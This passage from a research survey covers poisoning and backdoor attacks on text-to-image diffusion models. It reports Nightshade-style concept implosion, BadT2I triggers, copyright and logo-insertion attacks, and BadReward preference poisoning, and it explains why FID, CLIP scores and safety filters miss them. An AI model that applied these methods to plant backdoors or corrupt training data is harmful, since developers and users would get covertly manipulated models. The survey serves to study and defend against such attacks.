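Poisoning rarer words made little difference. When the researchers used dirty-label samples to poison 500 less common nouns, 39.2% of the pictures for a separate set of unpoisoned nouns were usable, compared with 37.5% when they poisoned the most common ones. AD was almost identical too, at 0.599 and 0.592.

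When an imploded model received a prompt with two objects, such as a dog wearing a hat, the noisy attention maps for the two words also looked alike. The model seemed unable to match each word to its part of the picture, as one would expect if words had become entangled.

### How much Alignment Difficulty explains

AD and damage rise together in these results, but the whole increase in AD came from the first part of the formula, the average mismatch between images and captions. The second part, which compares distances between examples, fell slightly under dirty-label attack, from 0.149 to 0.144. AD therefore mainly measured how much false data the training set contained, and it is unsurprising that more false data did more harm.

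The main experiment increased the total amount of poison and the number of poisoned concepts together. A sharper test would keep the total fixed and vary the number of concepts. The closest to this is a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. Ding and colleagues updated a model with 5,000 images from 100 classes and mislabelled all the images in some of the classes. With 10 classes mislabelled, a tenth of the training data was false, yet accuracy on unpoisoned classes only fell from 73.5% to 72.4%. In the main experiment, 8% dirty-label poison across 100 concepts reduced the share of pictures that matched unpoisoned words from 90% to 66%.

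The two tests used different data and different ways of scoring, so they can't be compared closely. But like the results for the model trained from scratch, they hint that spreading poison over many concepts does more harm than concentrating it. Accuracy on the unpoisoned ImageNet classes eventually collapsed to 19%, when all 100 classes were mislabelled and the training set contained no true captions.

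On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, unpoisoned classes also lost accuracy, but the loss didn't grow as the researchers poisoned more classes. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, since a model has enough capacity to learn ten labels and a few false links between them. This fits the conjecture, but it also means small datasets are poorly suited to studying implosion.

AD values also aren't comparable between the two kinds of poison. Clean-label poison on 500 concepts had a slightly lower AD than dirty-label poison on 100 concepts (0.465 against 0.470), but left fewer usable pictures (47.3% against 57.6%). This is probably because the researchers calculated AD with CLIP, while clean-label alterations are designed to fool the generator's image encoder. CLIP still processes an altered picture of a bird much like an ordinary one, so AD probably understates how misleading the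 example is for the generator.

For the same number of concepts, dirty-label poison did more damage than clean-label poison. In the earlier experiments, Nightshade was far stronger than mislabelled pictures, but those were varied pictures from the web. For their dirty-label samples, Ding and colleagues had a generator draw typical examples of each destination concept, as Nightshade does for the pictures it imitates. The result supports the view that Nightshade's strength comes from the consistency of its samples, and that disguising them reduces that strength.

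### The part played by the image encoder and decoder

The same poisoned data, with the same AD, affected the models quite differently. When a dirty-label attack targeted 100 concepts, the share of usable pictures fell from 89% to 18% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 88% to 50% for SDXL and from 88% to 58% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Ding and colleagues suspect the feature extractor, which consists of the image encoder and decoder. The developers of the two newer models trained theirs further on high-quality pictures. When an imploding model produces a latent that resembles no real picture, a decoder trained this way may be unable to turn it into a recognisable image. That would explain the blocks of solid colour from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

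The evidence for this is mixed. SDXL did worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5 only at 100 poisoned concepts. It produced slightly more usable pictures at 250 (46% against 42%) and at 500 (38% against 36%), although the researchers describe both newer models as degrading faster. The models also differ in other ways, including their text encoders.

The idea would be fairly easy to test. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder but have different decoders, so someone could take latents from a poisoned copy of 2.1 and decode them with 1.5's decoder. If recognisable objects appeared where there had been blocks of colour, 2.1's decoder would be the cause of the failure.

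The results were less regular when models were trained from scratch. The share of usable pictures fell from 73% to 52% with 100 poisoned concepts and to 47% with 250, then rose to 48% with 500, even though AD kept increasing. The paper lists 40 poison samples per concept, but its formula for a training set of this size gives 120. The AD values match those from the fine-tuning experiments, which makes 120 more likely.

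Most of the evidence for implosion comes from researchers connected with Nightshade. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some outside support in *Awakening the Hydra*. They found that most of the backdoor and poisoning methods they tested made models less accurate on ordinary prompts as the number of planted concepts rose from 50 to 500.

### Repairing an imploded model

More training on clean data repairs some of the damage. Ding and colleagues took a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had imploded after clean-label poisoning of 500 concepts and continued to train it on clean pairs only. Before the extra training, 56.6% of its pictures matched their prompts, compared with 90% for a clean model.

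| Clean pairs added | Pictures that matched the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6% |
| 5,000 | 66.0% |
| 10,000 | 70.2% |
| 20,000 | 71.5% |
| 30,000 | 73.3% |

After 30,000 clean pairs, the model had recovered half of what it had lost, and more than half of that recovery came from the first 5,000. Poisoned and unpoisoned words improved by similar amounts. The researchers conclude that going back to the last version saved before the poisoning is probably more efficient. Shan and colleagues likewise see few alternatives, because current methods for making a model forget particular training data don't work well at this scale.

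The experiment stopped at 30,000 pairs, fewer than the 50,000 in the poisoned update, and a company could use far more. The last 10,000 pairs added less than two points, so a full recovery could be slow, but it remains possible. The experiment also measured only how well the pictures matched their prompts, not whether they became as attractive as before.

Going back to an earlier version of the model also has drawbacks. The developer has to know roughly when the poison entered and must have kept a copy from before then, and the model loses whatever else it has learned since. The poisoned pictures are still in the training collection, so before training again, the developer would need to find them or leave out everything collected after the saved version.

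## Backdoor experiments: errors that appear on cue or look correct

An imploded model is easy to notice because it produces bad images for any prompt. A backdoored model produces normal images until someone types the trigger, so its developer may release it without noticing anything wrong. Some poisoning attacks need no trigger but are just as easy to overlook, because the resulting images match the prompt and look good.

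### Why ordinary quality tests miss these errors

Developers often test a generator by giving it thousands of everyday captions and calculating FID and an average CLIP alignment score. If no caption contains the trigger, the test never activates the backdoor, and the scores are those of an unpoisoned model. Even if a dozen captions contained it, the wrong pictures would hardly change an average over thousands.

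Poisoning without a trigger is usually easier to discover, because anyone who asks for a dog can see when the model gives them a cat. Users would be just as quick to notice the hateful memes that Wu and colleagues got from the prompt "a photo of a cat".

But these scores don't reveal some errors, even when the errors appear in the test pictures. If someone asks for a backpack on a hill and the model adds a small logo to the backpack, the picture still matches the prompt and looks like a photograph. A tester would have to look for logos to find the error.

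Backdoor experiments also differ in what the attacker controls. In some, the attacker changes only the training data, and the developer trains the model as usual. In others, the attacker trains the model and then hands it over. Pan and colleagues compared five earlier attacks on diffusion models and found that all five changed the training objective as well as the data, and three also changed how the finished model generates pictures. Such attacks show what someone can hide in a model, but they don't show what poisoned data alone would do to a model trained as usual.

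### A patch, an object or a style on cue

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) used a method called BadT2I to put several backdoors into copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The trigger was an invisible character, so a prompt with it looked the same as one without it. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger added a fixed image to the top left corner of the picture, replaced one object with another, or changed the picture's style.

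| Effect of the trigger | Success rate | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 12.97 |
| Adds a patch (three versions) | 88.5–98.8% | 13.00–13.44 |
| Turns a dog into a cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Turns a motorbike into a bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Changes the style (three versions) | 60.1–75.7% | 13.16–13.25 |

A developer who relied on FID would have found nothing wrong. The models with an object backdoor even scored slightly better than the original. The success rates come from classifiers that the researchers trained to recognise each change.

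The patch took 2,000 training steps, while the objects and styles took 8,000, probably because the patch consists of the same pixels every time. The object backdoor also spread to a related word, "puppy", which had not appeared in the backdoor training. With the trigger, a prompt for a puppy produced a kitten.

Zhai and colleagues also plotted cross-attention maps for the trigger. In the object example, the map highlighted the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. In the style example, it covered the whole picture. This fits Shan and colleagues' suggestion that a style is present everywhere in an image, although styles were no easier to corrupt than objects in these tests.

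Each object backdoor used only 500 image-caption pairs, 250 for each of the two objects. The share of poison doesn't mean much here, though, because the researchers controlled the training. They added a second objective that penalised the model whenever it responded to a clean prompt differently from the original model. When they trained a patch backdoor without this objective, both FID and patch accuracy got worse.

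Another test shows even more clearly how much the altered training helped hide the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the invisible character with the phrase "I love diffusion" and trained the model normally, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words. They had to change the training again to stop this. With poisoned data alone, users might have triggered the backdoor by accident.

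The patch backdoor was still largely intact after 10,000 more steps of ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Duan and colleagues' "joker" backdoor faded during preference tuning on clean data. The prompts in that tuning contained "joker". Zhai and colleagues' backdoor also disappeared quickly when they included its trigger in the captions during further training. Clean training may therefore remove a backdoor mainly when the training data contains the trigger. A common word could easily appear there by chance, but an invisible character is unlikely to.

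In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang and colleagues describe a way to stop many backdoors in one model from interfering with each other. They report about 95% success for 500 pairs of concepts planted by eight simulated attackers. Their method also relies on specially designed training, so the result doesn't show that uncoordinated poison on the web could do the same.

### What poisoned data does without altered training

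Pan and colleagues changed only the data. In their garbage-truck experiment, they counted wrong objects and also trained a classifier to check the generated pictures for the stamp that marked the mislabelled photographs. The prompt for a garbage truck produced these results:

- 54% of the pictures showed something else and had the stamp.
- 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the stamp.
- 0.5% showed something else without the stamp.
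- 26.1% showed a garbage truck without the stamp.

The stamped garbage trucks are the most surprising result, because no genuine photograph of a garbage truck in the training data had the stamp. The model evidently learned the stamp as part of what "garbage truck" means, then added it to correctly drawn trucks.

In total, 73.4% of the pictures had the stamp. The relevant comparison is with the stamp's share of the training pictures captioned "garbage truck", about 47% if the classes were equal in size, rather than with the 10% poisoning rate. The table gives the same comparison at a lower poisoning rate and for another set of photographs, in which the target was binoculars.

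| Target | Poisoning rate | Share of target's training pictures with stamp | Generated: wrong object with stamp | Generated: right object with stamp | Generated: all with stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 5% | about 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Garbage truck | 10% | about 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Binoculars | 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Binoculars | 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

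In every case, the stamp was more common in the generated pictures than in the training pictures for the same prompt. Pan and colleagues call the stamp a "trigger" and this increase "trigger amplification".

Guidance may be part of the cause. This setting makes a generator follow the prompt more closely by exaggerating whatever the prompt changes in the picture. If the stamp helps distinguish "garbage truck" pictures from others, guidance would exaggerate it too. Stronger guidance did make the stamp more common, especially at the 10% rate, although the amount of poison had a larger effect.

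At a poisoning rate of 1%, most stamped pictures still showed garbage trucks. Wrong objects outnumbered stamped trucks only at higher rates. A test that checks whether the picture shows the right object could therefore miss a lightly poisoned model.

Pan and colleagues also tested the false captions and the stamps separately. Models trained on false captions without stamps generated wrong objects but no stamps, while those trained on stamped pictures with correct captions generated stamps but no wrong objects. The correctly captioned pictures also contained noise designed to fool an image classifier, but it had little effect on the generator. Nightshade's pixel changes can redirect a concept when the classifier noise couldn't, probably because they are designed for a generator's own image encoder.

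The paper includes a small direct comparison with BadT2I, using 500 pictures of cats and dogs. The aim was to produce cats with a patch instead of dogs. With half of the data poisoned, BadT2I's altered training achieved this in 58.4% of pictures and poisoned data alone in 53.2%. At a 10% poisoning rate, the figures were 11.6% and 8.4%. Image quality was also better with BadT2I, with an FID of 13.1 to 13.2 compared with 14.9 to 15.2 for data alone (lower is better). In this example at least, most of the success came from the poisoned data, and the altered training added a little.

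### Copies of copyrighted pictures

A generated picture can match its prompt perfectly and still copy someone's work. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested an attack called SilentBadDiffusion, in which a copyright owner tries to make a model reproduce their picture so that they can sue its developer. The attack changes only the fine-tuning data.

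Each poisoned picture shows one element of the copyrighted picture in new surroundings, with a caption that describes the element accurately. None of the poisoned pictures closely resembles the original. The trigger is a prompt that describes all the elements together, which leads the model to combine them into something close to the original. Because the captions are accurate, a filter for mismatched captions would probably not reject the pairs.

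Versions of Stable Diffusion could reproduce copyrighted images in response to a trigger after fine-tuning on data that was 0.20% poison. The researchers counted a picture as a copy if a copy-detection program gave it a similarity score above 0.5. They report that the models did about as well as before on prompts without the trigger.

Someone has to compare the picture with the original to find this error, because a faithful copy contains everything the prompt asks for and would pass a check against the prompt. Users are unlikely to set off the backdoor by chance, because they would have to describe the same combination of elements.

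The researchers compared five versions of Stable Diffusion and found that the more advanced ones needed fewer training steps before the attack worked. They attribute this to the advanced models being better at memorising details and at combining several things in one picture. If that is right, this kind of attack could become easier as generators improve. The same reasoning doesn't extend to identity swaps, because those depend on overriding a word's meaning, not on combining elements the model has learned correctly.

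### Logos that nobody asked for

*Silent Branding Attack* changes only the training data and needs no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. The idea came from an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all included the same toy in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. When they asked the model for "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every generated picture.

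This happens because no word in the captions accounts for the toy, so the network can't learn to link the toy to one word and leave it out when that word is missing. Training reduces the network's error by making the toy more likely in any picture.

*Silent Branding Attack* uses a logo instead of the toy. A program blends the logo into existing pictures without changing their captions. The researchers tested 14 logos, eight of which the model had not seen before. They used large collections of high-quality images and small collections for learning a style. They report high success rates, with no loss of image quality or prompt matching.

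In this scenario, the victim downloads a dataset that the attacker has already edited and trains on it. The attack depends on repetition, and the attacker can put the logo in a large share of the dataset's pictures. Someone who posted altered pictures on the web would have much less control over how often the logo appeared in a developer's training data.

In more recent work, the visible error comes from a model that was not poisoned. Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, studied what can happen when people generate a picture with one model and edit it with another. They fine-tuned copies of the generator FLUX.1-dev to hide a faint logo in the background of their pictures. When an unpoisoned editing model changed such a picture, it sometimes drew the logo clearly on an object. For example, a person might ask for a handbag and get one with the Chanel logo.

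The researchers made a separate model for each of six logos and used 1,000 prompts to create the training pictures. Among pictures that contained a hidden logo, Gemini made it visible in 44.2% of edits and GPT in 43.2%. Without the attack, the rate was close to zero. In about 32% of cases, the edit revealed a logo that had been invisible in the first picture. The researchers judged invisibility with a formula for what an average viewer can perceive, so real viewers might have noticed some of these logos.

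These rates apply to edits that suit the logo. In a related test, the researchers added a faint Mercedes-Benz logo to pictures. Gemini drew the logo in 45% of edits that added a car but only 4% of those that added a bag. The rate across all the edits people request would therefore be much lower.

Before any editing, the poisoned models' pictures matched their prompts only slightly less well than the original model's. But this attack altered the training procedure and the weights. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with the *Silent Branding Attack* method. That model rarely added a logo, and any logo it added was visible. This suggests that the faint logos depended on the special training, so poisoned data alone probably could not produce them.

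### Skewed pictures of people

A backdoor can also change how often a feature appears. A model that makes nearly every chief executive bald is biased, even though each picture looks normal on its own. To detect the bias, a tester has to generate many pictures and compare how often baldness appears with the rate in a control model's pictures.

Duan and colleagues measured several biases of this kind using an earlier attack, B², which poisons the image-caption pairs used for fine-tuning, and their own attack, BadReward, which poisons the comparisons used for preference tuning. A picture counted as having the feature if at least two of three vision-language models detected it. The ranges in the last column cover two methods of preference tuning.

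| Model | Phrase in the prompt | Feature | Clean model | B² | BadReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | "CEO" | bald | 5% | 80% | 54–63% |
| SDXL | "old" | glasses | 27% | 97% | 84–97% |
| SDXL | "attractive lady" | black skin | 2% | 63% | 52–88% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | "CEO" | bald | 9% | 77% | 65–92% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | "old" | glasses | 8% | 72% | 88–92% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | "attractive lady" | black skin | 2% | 92% | 68–88% |

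The clean model's rate matters most for "old" because more than a quarter of the people in these pictures already wore glasses before SDXL was poisoned. The rate after poisoning, taken alone, therefore overstates the change.

These triggers are common words, which makes the attacks hard to distinguish from concept poisoning. Users would set them off often, but each picture would still fit its prompt. That could hide the error better than a rare trigger would.

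### Poisoned preference data

BadReward doesn't change the developer's training procedure. In its more realistic form, the attacker can't choose the labels either, and can only submit pairs of pictures for people to compare. One picture in each pair is better, so people tend to choose it. But the attacker has altered its pixels so that an image encoder used in training detects the planned feature in it, such as baldness. The model then learns to favour that feature. The attacker needs to know which encoder the developer uses.

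The clean dataset had 44,900 comparisons, and poisoning it at 2% would add about 900 more. In a small test, people preferred the altered picture in 92% of 120 poisoned pairs and flagged only one pair as suspicious. A developer who asked a second group of people to check the labels would probably keep most of the poisoned pairs.

One of the two tuning methods first trains a reward model to predict which pictures people prefer, then repeatedly adjusts the generator to produce pictures that score highly. Duan and colleagues argue that this repetition amplifies a small bias in the reward model. The attack worked about as well with the other method, which trains directly on the comparisons without such a loop, so amplification may help but isn't necessary.

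On 1,920 general prompts, poisoning changed the scores for prompt matching and appeal by less than 1%, and FID improved slightly. On prompts with the triggers, FID worsened by 21% for SDXL and 18% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, so only someone who already knew which prompts to use could measure the damage.

Safety filters didn't help much either. The researchers tried two filters on six goals, which included strawberries for "fruit" and blood for "traffic accident". For the five harmless features, neither filter lowered the rate by more than three percentage points, since the filters are meant to block unsafe content, not glasses or strawberries. One filter cut the rate for blood from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three quarters of the pictures for that goal.

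BadReward's highest success rate was 96.88%, but it failed on one goal. The researchers tried to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in a flat anime style, and succeeded in 2% of pictures with one tuning method and 16% with the other. The clean model had drawn no such cats in 256 attempts. The researchers suspect that the model could hardly draw them, which would leave preference tuning with little to reinforce. On SDXL, which occasionally drew anime cats before the attack, the rates were 53% and 83%.

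Duan and colleagues also ran Nightshade on the same six goals, giving some evidence from outside the Chicago team. They counted how often the planned feature appeared, whereas Shan and colleagues counted any failure to draw the target. Nightshade produced the planned feature in 44% to 91% of SDXL's pictures and in 52% (for the anime cats) to 94% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. This suggests that Nightshade can steer models towards a chosen result, including a newer one that uses a transformer. But these goals mostly add a feature to the right subject, which may be easier than turning a dog into a cat.

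## The same errors in models nobody poisoned

Image generators left out objects, mixed up colours and drew extra fingers before Nightshade existed, and many still do. A strange picture is therefore weak evidence of poisoning until we know how often the same model would have drawn it anyway. Some of these ordinary errors come from how generators draw, and others from training data that nobody meant to corrupt.

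### Missing objects and misplaced colours

*Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes two faults in the generators of its time. In "catastrophic neglect", the model leaves out one or more subjects in the prompt. In incorrect attribute binding, it gives a colour or other attribute to the wrong subject, or to none. In one of the paper's examples, the model made a bench yellow when that colour belonged to something else in the prompt.

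Neglect starts in the cross-attention layers. At each location in the picture, the attention weights of all the words add up to one, so the words compete for space. *Grounded Compositional and Diverse Text-to-3D with Pretrained Multi-View Diffusion Model* (2024), which builds on the earlier method, explains the condition for a word to show up in the picture: at least one patch of its attention map should have a high weight. The remedy in *Attend-and-Excite* measures how far the picture is from meeting that condition:

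$$L = \max_{s \in S}\left(1 - \max\left(\text{Gaussian}(A_t^s)\right)\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of subject words, and $A_t^s$ is the slightly smoothed attention map for the word $s$ at step $t$. Suppose the prompt asks for a cat and a bench. If the highest weight in any patch is 0.8 for "bench" and 0.1 for "cat", the loss is 0.9, which comes from "cat". The program then adjusts the half-finished latent to increase the attention to "cat" and continues denoising.

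Strengthening the word "cat" doesn't change the model's weights, so if a cat then appears, the model could already draw one. In a model poisoned to turn dogs into cats, strengthening "dog" should only produce a clearer cat, though nobody seems to have tried it.

The two faults are connected. If the prompt asks for a blue cat and the model draws no cat, it may colour something else blue. *Attend-and-Excite* reports that getting the model to draw the missing subjects also tends to attach attributes to the right objects.

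The best current generators make these mistakes much less often. GenEval, a benchmark, includes 100 prompts that test colour binding. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which uses GenEval, notes that an image passes only if each colour is on the right object, not just somewhere in the picture. *EPIC* describes the benchmark as substantially saturated, meaning the strongest models now score so high that it hardly separates them.

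Weaker models still fail often. The baseline in *DRM* (2026), a paper on preference tuning, scored 0.50 on GenEval's counting prompts and 0.52 on attribute binding. After tuning, the scores were 0.80 and 0.70. Some of the remaining failures may be scoring errors by GenEval. When GPT-5.5 re-examined pictures that GenEval had marked as wrong in *EPIC*, it judged 75 of 90 colour-binding failures and 35 of 41 counting failures to be correct.

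The type of error has changed too. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) sorted the errors of several recent generators into categories. When Gemini 3 Pro Image missed a request, the main problems were wrong numbers of objects (9 cases) and wrong spatial relations (7). FLUX.2 had 8 wrong counts and left out a requested element 4 times. Ideogram 3.0 omitted elements more often. So when the leading models miss a request, they mostly draw the right kind of object in the wrong number, unlike an identity swap, which produces the wrong kind. Apart from missed requests, the most common errors across all the models were garbled text and distorted geometry.

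No single background error rate applies to all generators. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 generators from 1 to 10 on how well their pictures matched the prompts. The averages ranged from 2.69 for GLM Image to 8.96 for GPT Image 2. These ratings don't measure error rates, but they vary so widely that a clean version of one model can't serve as the control for another.

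Neglect mostly affects prompts with several subjects. Poisoning experiments usually ask for a single subject, which clean models mostly draw correctly. If a model draws a dog for "a photo of a dog" but leaves it out of "a dog on a yellow bench", neglect is a more likely explanation than poisoning.

### Samples that fall between two clusters

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, propose an explanation for extra fingers that does not depend on captions, true or false. A "mode" is a cluster of similar training examples. In mode interpolation, a diffusion model generates something between two clusters, where there are no training examples.

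Their simplest experiment used numbers instead of pictures. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each cluster, and had it generate 100 million more. Most of the new numbers fell within the clusters, but some fell in the gaps between them. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the center of the nearest cluster, so it would almost never appear in the training data.

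The reason is easiest to see with just two clusters, treated as single points at 1 and 2. Suppose the network receives a noisy value $x$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The guess that minimises the squared error is then:

$$\hat{x}_0 = 1 + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1.5)/s^2}}$$

For $x = 1.6$, the best guess is 1.60 when $s$ is 0.5, because the value could have come from either point. When $s$ falls to 0.1, the best guess is almost exactly 2. Near the end of denoising, the correct curve is therefore close to a vertical step at 1.5, where values below 1.5 go to 1 and values above it go to 2. A neural network tends to learn a smoother curve. If it outputs 1.7 where the correct guess is 2, the value can get stuck between 1 and 2.

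Aithal and colleagues checked this by replacing the network's estimate with the exact one for their data, and the in-between values disappeared. More training data and greater distance between clusters also made these values rarer. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer values fell between it and its neighbour. In a grid of 25 clusters, the model interpolated only between nearest neighbours.

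With pictures, the blending can happen in the network's internal representation instead of in the pixels. The researchers trained a model on simple images in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appeared at most once. About 5% of the generated images contained the same shape twice. Inside the network, images with two squares lay between images with one square near the top and images with one near the bottom.

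By the same reasoning, a dog halfway between two ordinary poses could end up with the legs of both. This could explain the six-legged dog in the Nightshade paper without poison or competing associations between dogs and cats, although it is an inference from results about squares.

The researchers then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands from 190 people, taken against a white background. It still generated some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight fingers. Of roughly 130 generated images they labelled, 40 showed the wrong number of fingers. The training set contained no deformed hands. It also had no hands holding cups or half hidden in a crowd, and such images are another common explanation for the problem.

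### Finger counts and sampling settings

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025), Fu, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect more systematically. They fine-tuned a latent diffusion model on 5,050 photographs that each showed exactly five fingers. One program set aside generated pictures too blurred or deformed to count, and another counted the fingers in the rest. Between about 11% and 16% of all the generated pictures had the wrong number of fingers, depending on the sampling method, the procedure that turns noise into a picture. Models trained on simpler subjects made fewer counting errors, at 5% to 10% for mugs, apples and clocks and under 4% for plain shapes.

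| Sampling method | Steps | Wrong number of fingers | Too blurred or deformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPM-Solver-1 | 25 | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| DPM-Solver-2 | 50 | 16.0% | 7.2% |
| DDPM | 1,000 | 10.8% | 2.4% |

All three rows come from the same trained model. Switching from the first sampling method to the second improved FID from 29.9 to 23.4 but produced more hands with the wrong number of fingers. A company that changed its sampling method to save time or sharpen its pictures could make hands worse without any new training data.

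Fu and colleagues also generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an ordinary text-to-image model, and found that sampling settings affected it in similar ways. This suggests that findings from the small models also apply to larger ones, but it doesn't prove that mode interpolation causes the errors. Aithal and colleagues offer that explanation only as a hypothesis for large generators. Training the model to draw a simple outline mask together with each hand did help, reducing wrong finger counts to between 9.7% and 11.4%, although FID got worse.

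### How often newer models draw malformed bodies

The rate depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write prompts for difficult pictures of people, such as specific hand gestures, people touching their own bodies and people handling objects. They removed ambiguous prompts, leaving 500. They used Gemini 3 Pro to judge the pictures, instructing it to flag only obvious, physically impossible errors. Eleven human raters also checked the pictures for anatomical faults.

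| Model | Prompts | Faulty according to Gemini | Faulty according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 500 difficult ones | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 500 difficult ones | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 1,250 descriptions of acrobatics, dance, drama and similar scenes | 22.3% | – |

Many of the published Nightshade examples were made with SDXL. On prompts like these, a clean copy of SDXL would give nearly every person an anatomical fault, so poisoning could hardly raise the rate. The figures are for people and don't directly measure faults in images of dogs. FLUX.1-dev's rate fell by almost half when the prompts changed, so a control has to receive the same prompts as the poisoned model.

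Neither model is among the leaders of 2026. *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider selection, with 600 pictures that Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX made from prompts with several interacting subjects. The study excluded six of its 29 participants as unreliable. Most of the remaining 23 found no defect in 136 of the pictures of objects and scenes (roughly 45%), but in only 18 of those that showed people or hands (roughly 6%).

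These defects go beyond anatomy. Participants often thought Imagen's pictures looked computer-generated, and half of its pictures were classified as having faults that affect the whole image. The prompts came from descriptions of real photographs, so a computer-generated look is close to what a user might report as style confusion. But it occurred across many subjects, whereas poison aimed at one style should mainly affect that style, similar styles and the artists associated with it.

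Hand faults were the most common label in all five collections of faulty pictures that Burgess and colleagues examined, with shares from 23.7% to 63.0%. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) found that the faults it kept from Midjourney were mostly in hands and limbs. It also found that Imagen 4 produced the fewest obvious structural defects of the generators considered in the paper.

Newer models usually do better, but not always. In *MagicMirror* (2025), a benchmark for visible faults, GPT-image-1 had the highest scores overall and for animals, but FLUX.1-dev beat the more recent Seedream 3.0 and Qwen-Image. The paper attributes Seedream's result to its richer pictures, which offer more opportunities for mistakes.

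### Captions that are wrong by accident

Web collections contain many false pairs that nobody planted, and small amounts of them can improve a generator. *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) compared models trained on clean, slightly corrupted and severely corrupted captions or class labels. The models trained on slightly corrupted data produced better and more varied pictures than those trained on clean data. The paper also supports this finding with a theoretical analysis.

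This finding is consistent with the poisoning experiments, because accidental errors usually link a word to many different wrong things. Suppose 10,000 captions contain "dog" and 100 of them belong to pictures without a dog. If those 100 pictures show sofas, beaches, birthday cakes and so on, the model sees few examples of any one wrong meaning. If all 100 show cats, they train the model to associate "dog" with cats, as a set of poison samples would.

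Accidental errors can be consistent too. In a hypothetical example, a shop might caption thousands of product photographs "dog" when they show only dog beds. A model trained on them might start drawing dog beds for "dog" as consistently as one would expect after an attack. The pictures would show that the word's meaning had changed in the model, but not whether anyone intended the change.

### A dose-response without an attacker

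*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained the same text-to-image model several times, changing only the training set. A classifier had marked 96,000 of about eight million pictures as unsafe, for reasons such as violence, nudity or self-harm. The researchers removed these pictures, left them in, or repeated them to raise their share. They then gave each model 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures and 1,000 safe prompts.

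| Unsafe share of training data | Training pictures | Unsafe training pictures | Unsafe outputs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.94 million | 0 | 16.6% | 28.1 |
| 1.2% | 7.94 million | 96,000 | 20.6% | 27.9 |
| 5% | 8.24 million | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.0 |
| 9.6% | 8.64 million | 829,000 | 26.4% | 27.7 |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 12,000 | 21.5% | 26.3 |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 96,000 | 26.2% | 26.8 |

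More unsafe training data led to more unsafe outputs, with most of the increase at low doses. The models in the second and last rows trained on the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, but the one with fewer safe pictures produced more unsafe outputs, which shows that the share of unsafe pictures mattered rather than the number. This agrees with Shan and colleagues' finding that the amount of poison needed in a model trained from scratch rises in proportion to the clean data. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but the same pattern.

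Quality scores didn't reveal the difference. FID barely changed among the four large training sets, and CLIP alignment stayed between 0.260 and 0.261. ImageReward, a score that predicts human preferences, showed no trend either. On safe prompts, every model produced unsafe pictures between 0.5% and 1.5% of the time. As with a backdoor, the problem appeared only on certain prompts, but these were requests for unsafe pictures rather than prompts containing an arbitrary trigger.

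The paper reports a 17-fold amplification because 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe and 20.6% of the outputs were. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the training pictures, because nine tenths of the prompts tried to elicit unsafe pictures. The model with no unsafe training data produced them 16.6% of the time, so the unsafe 1.2% added only about four percentage points.

Friedrich and colleagues trace part of the remaining 16.6% to the text encoder, which had learned from its own web data. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings, lowered the rate to 9.6%. An unwanted association can therefore reach a generator through a component its developers took from elsewhere, even if their own training images are clean.

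The study differs from poisoning because it changed how often a kind of picture appeared, and nobody gave the pictures deliberately false captions. It shows that small changes in the makeup of the data can alter what a model draws without affecting its quality scores, but it doesn't show a word taking on a new meaning.

### Damage from later training

A model uses the same weights for many abilities, so fine-tuning it on new data can make it worse at things those data leave out. Researchers call this forgetting. It makes poisoning especially hard to identify, because both can begin with an update to the model.

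Even clean data can make a model produce more unsafe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all of their models on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of which their classifier had marked as unsafe. The share of unsafe outputs rose in every model, by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points. For the model that had never trained on unsafe pictures, it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, almost the same rate as after pretraining on 5% unsafe data. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones, which would make the rise more a side effect of improvement than a case of forgetting.

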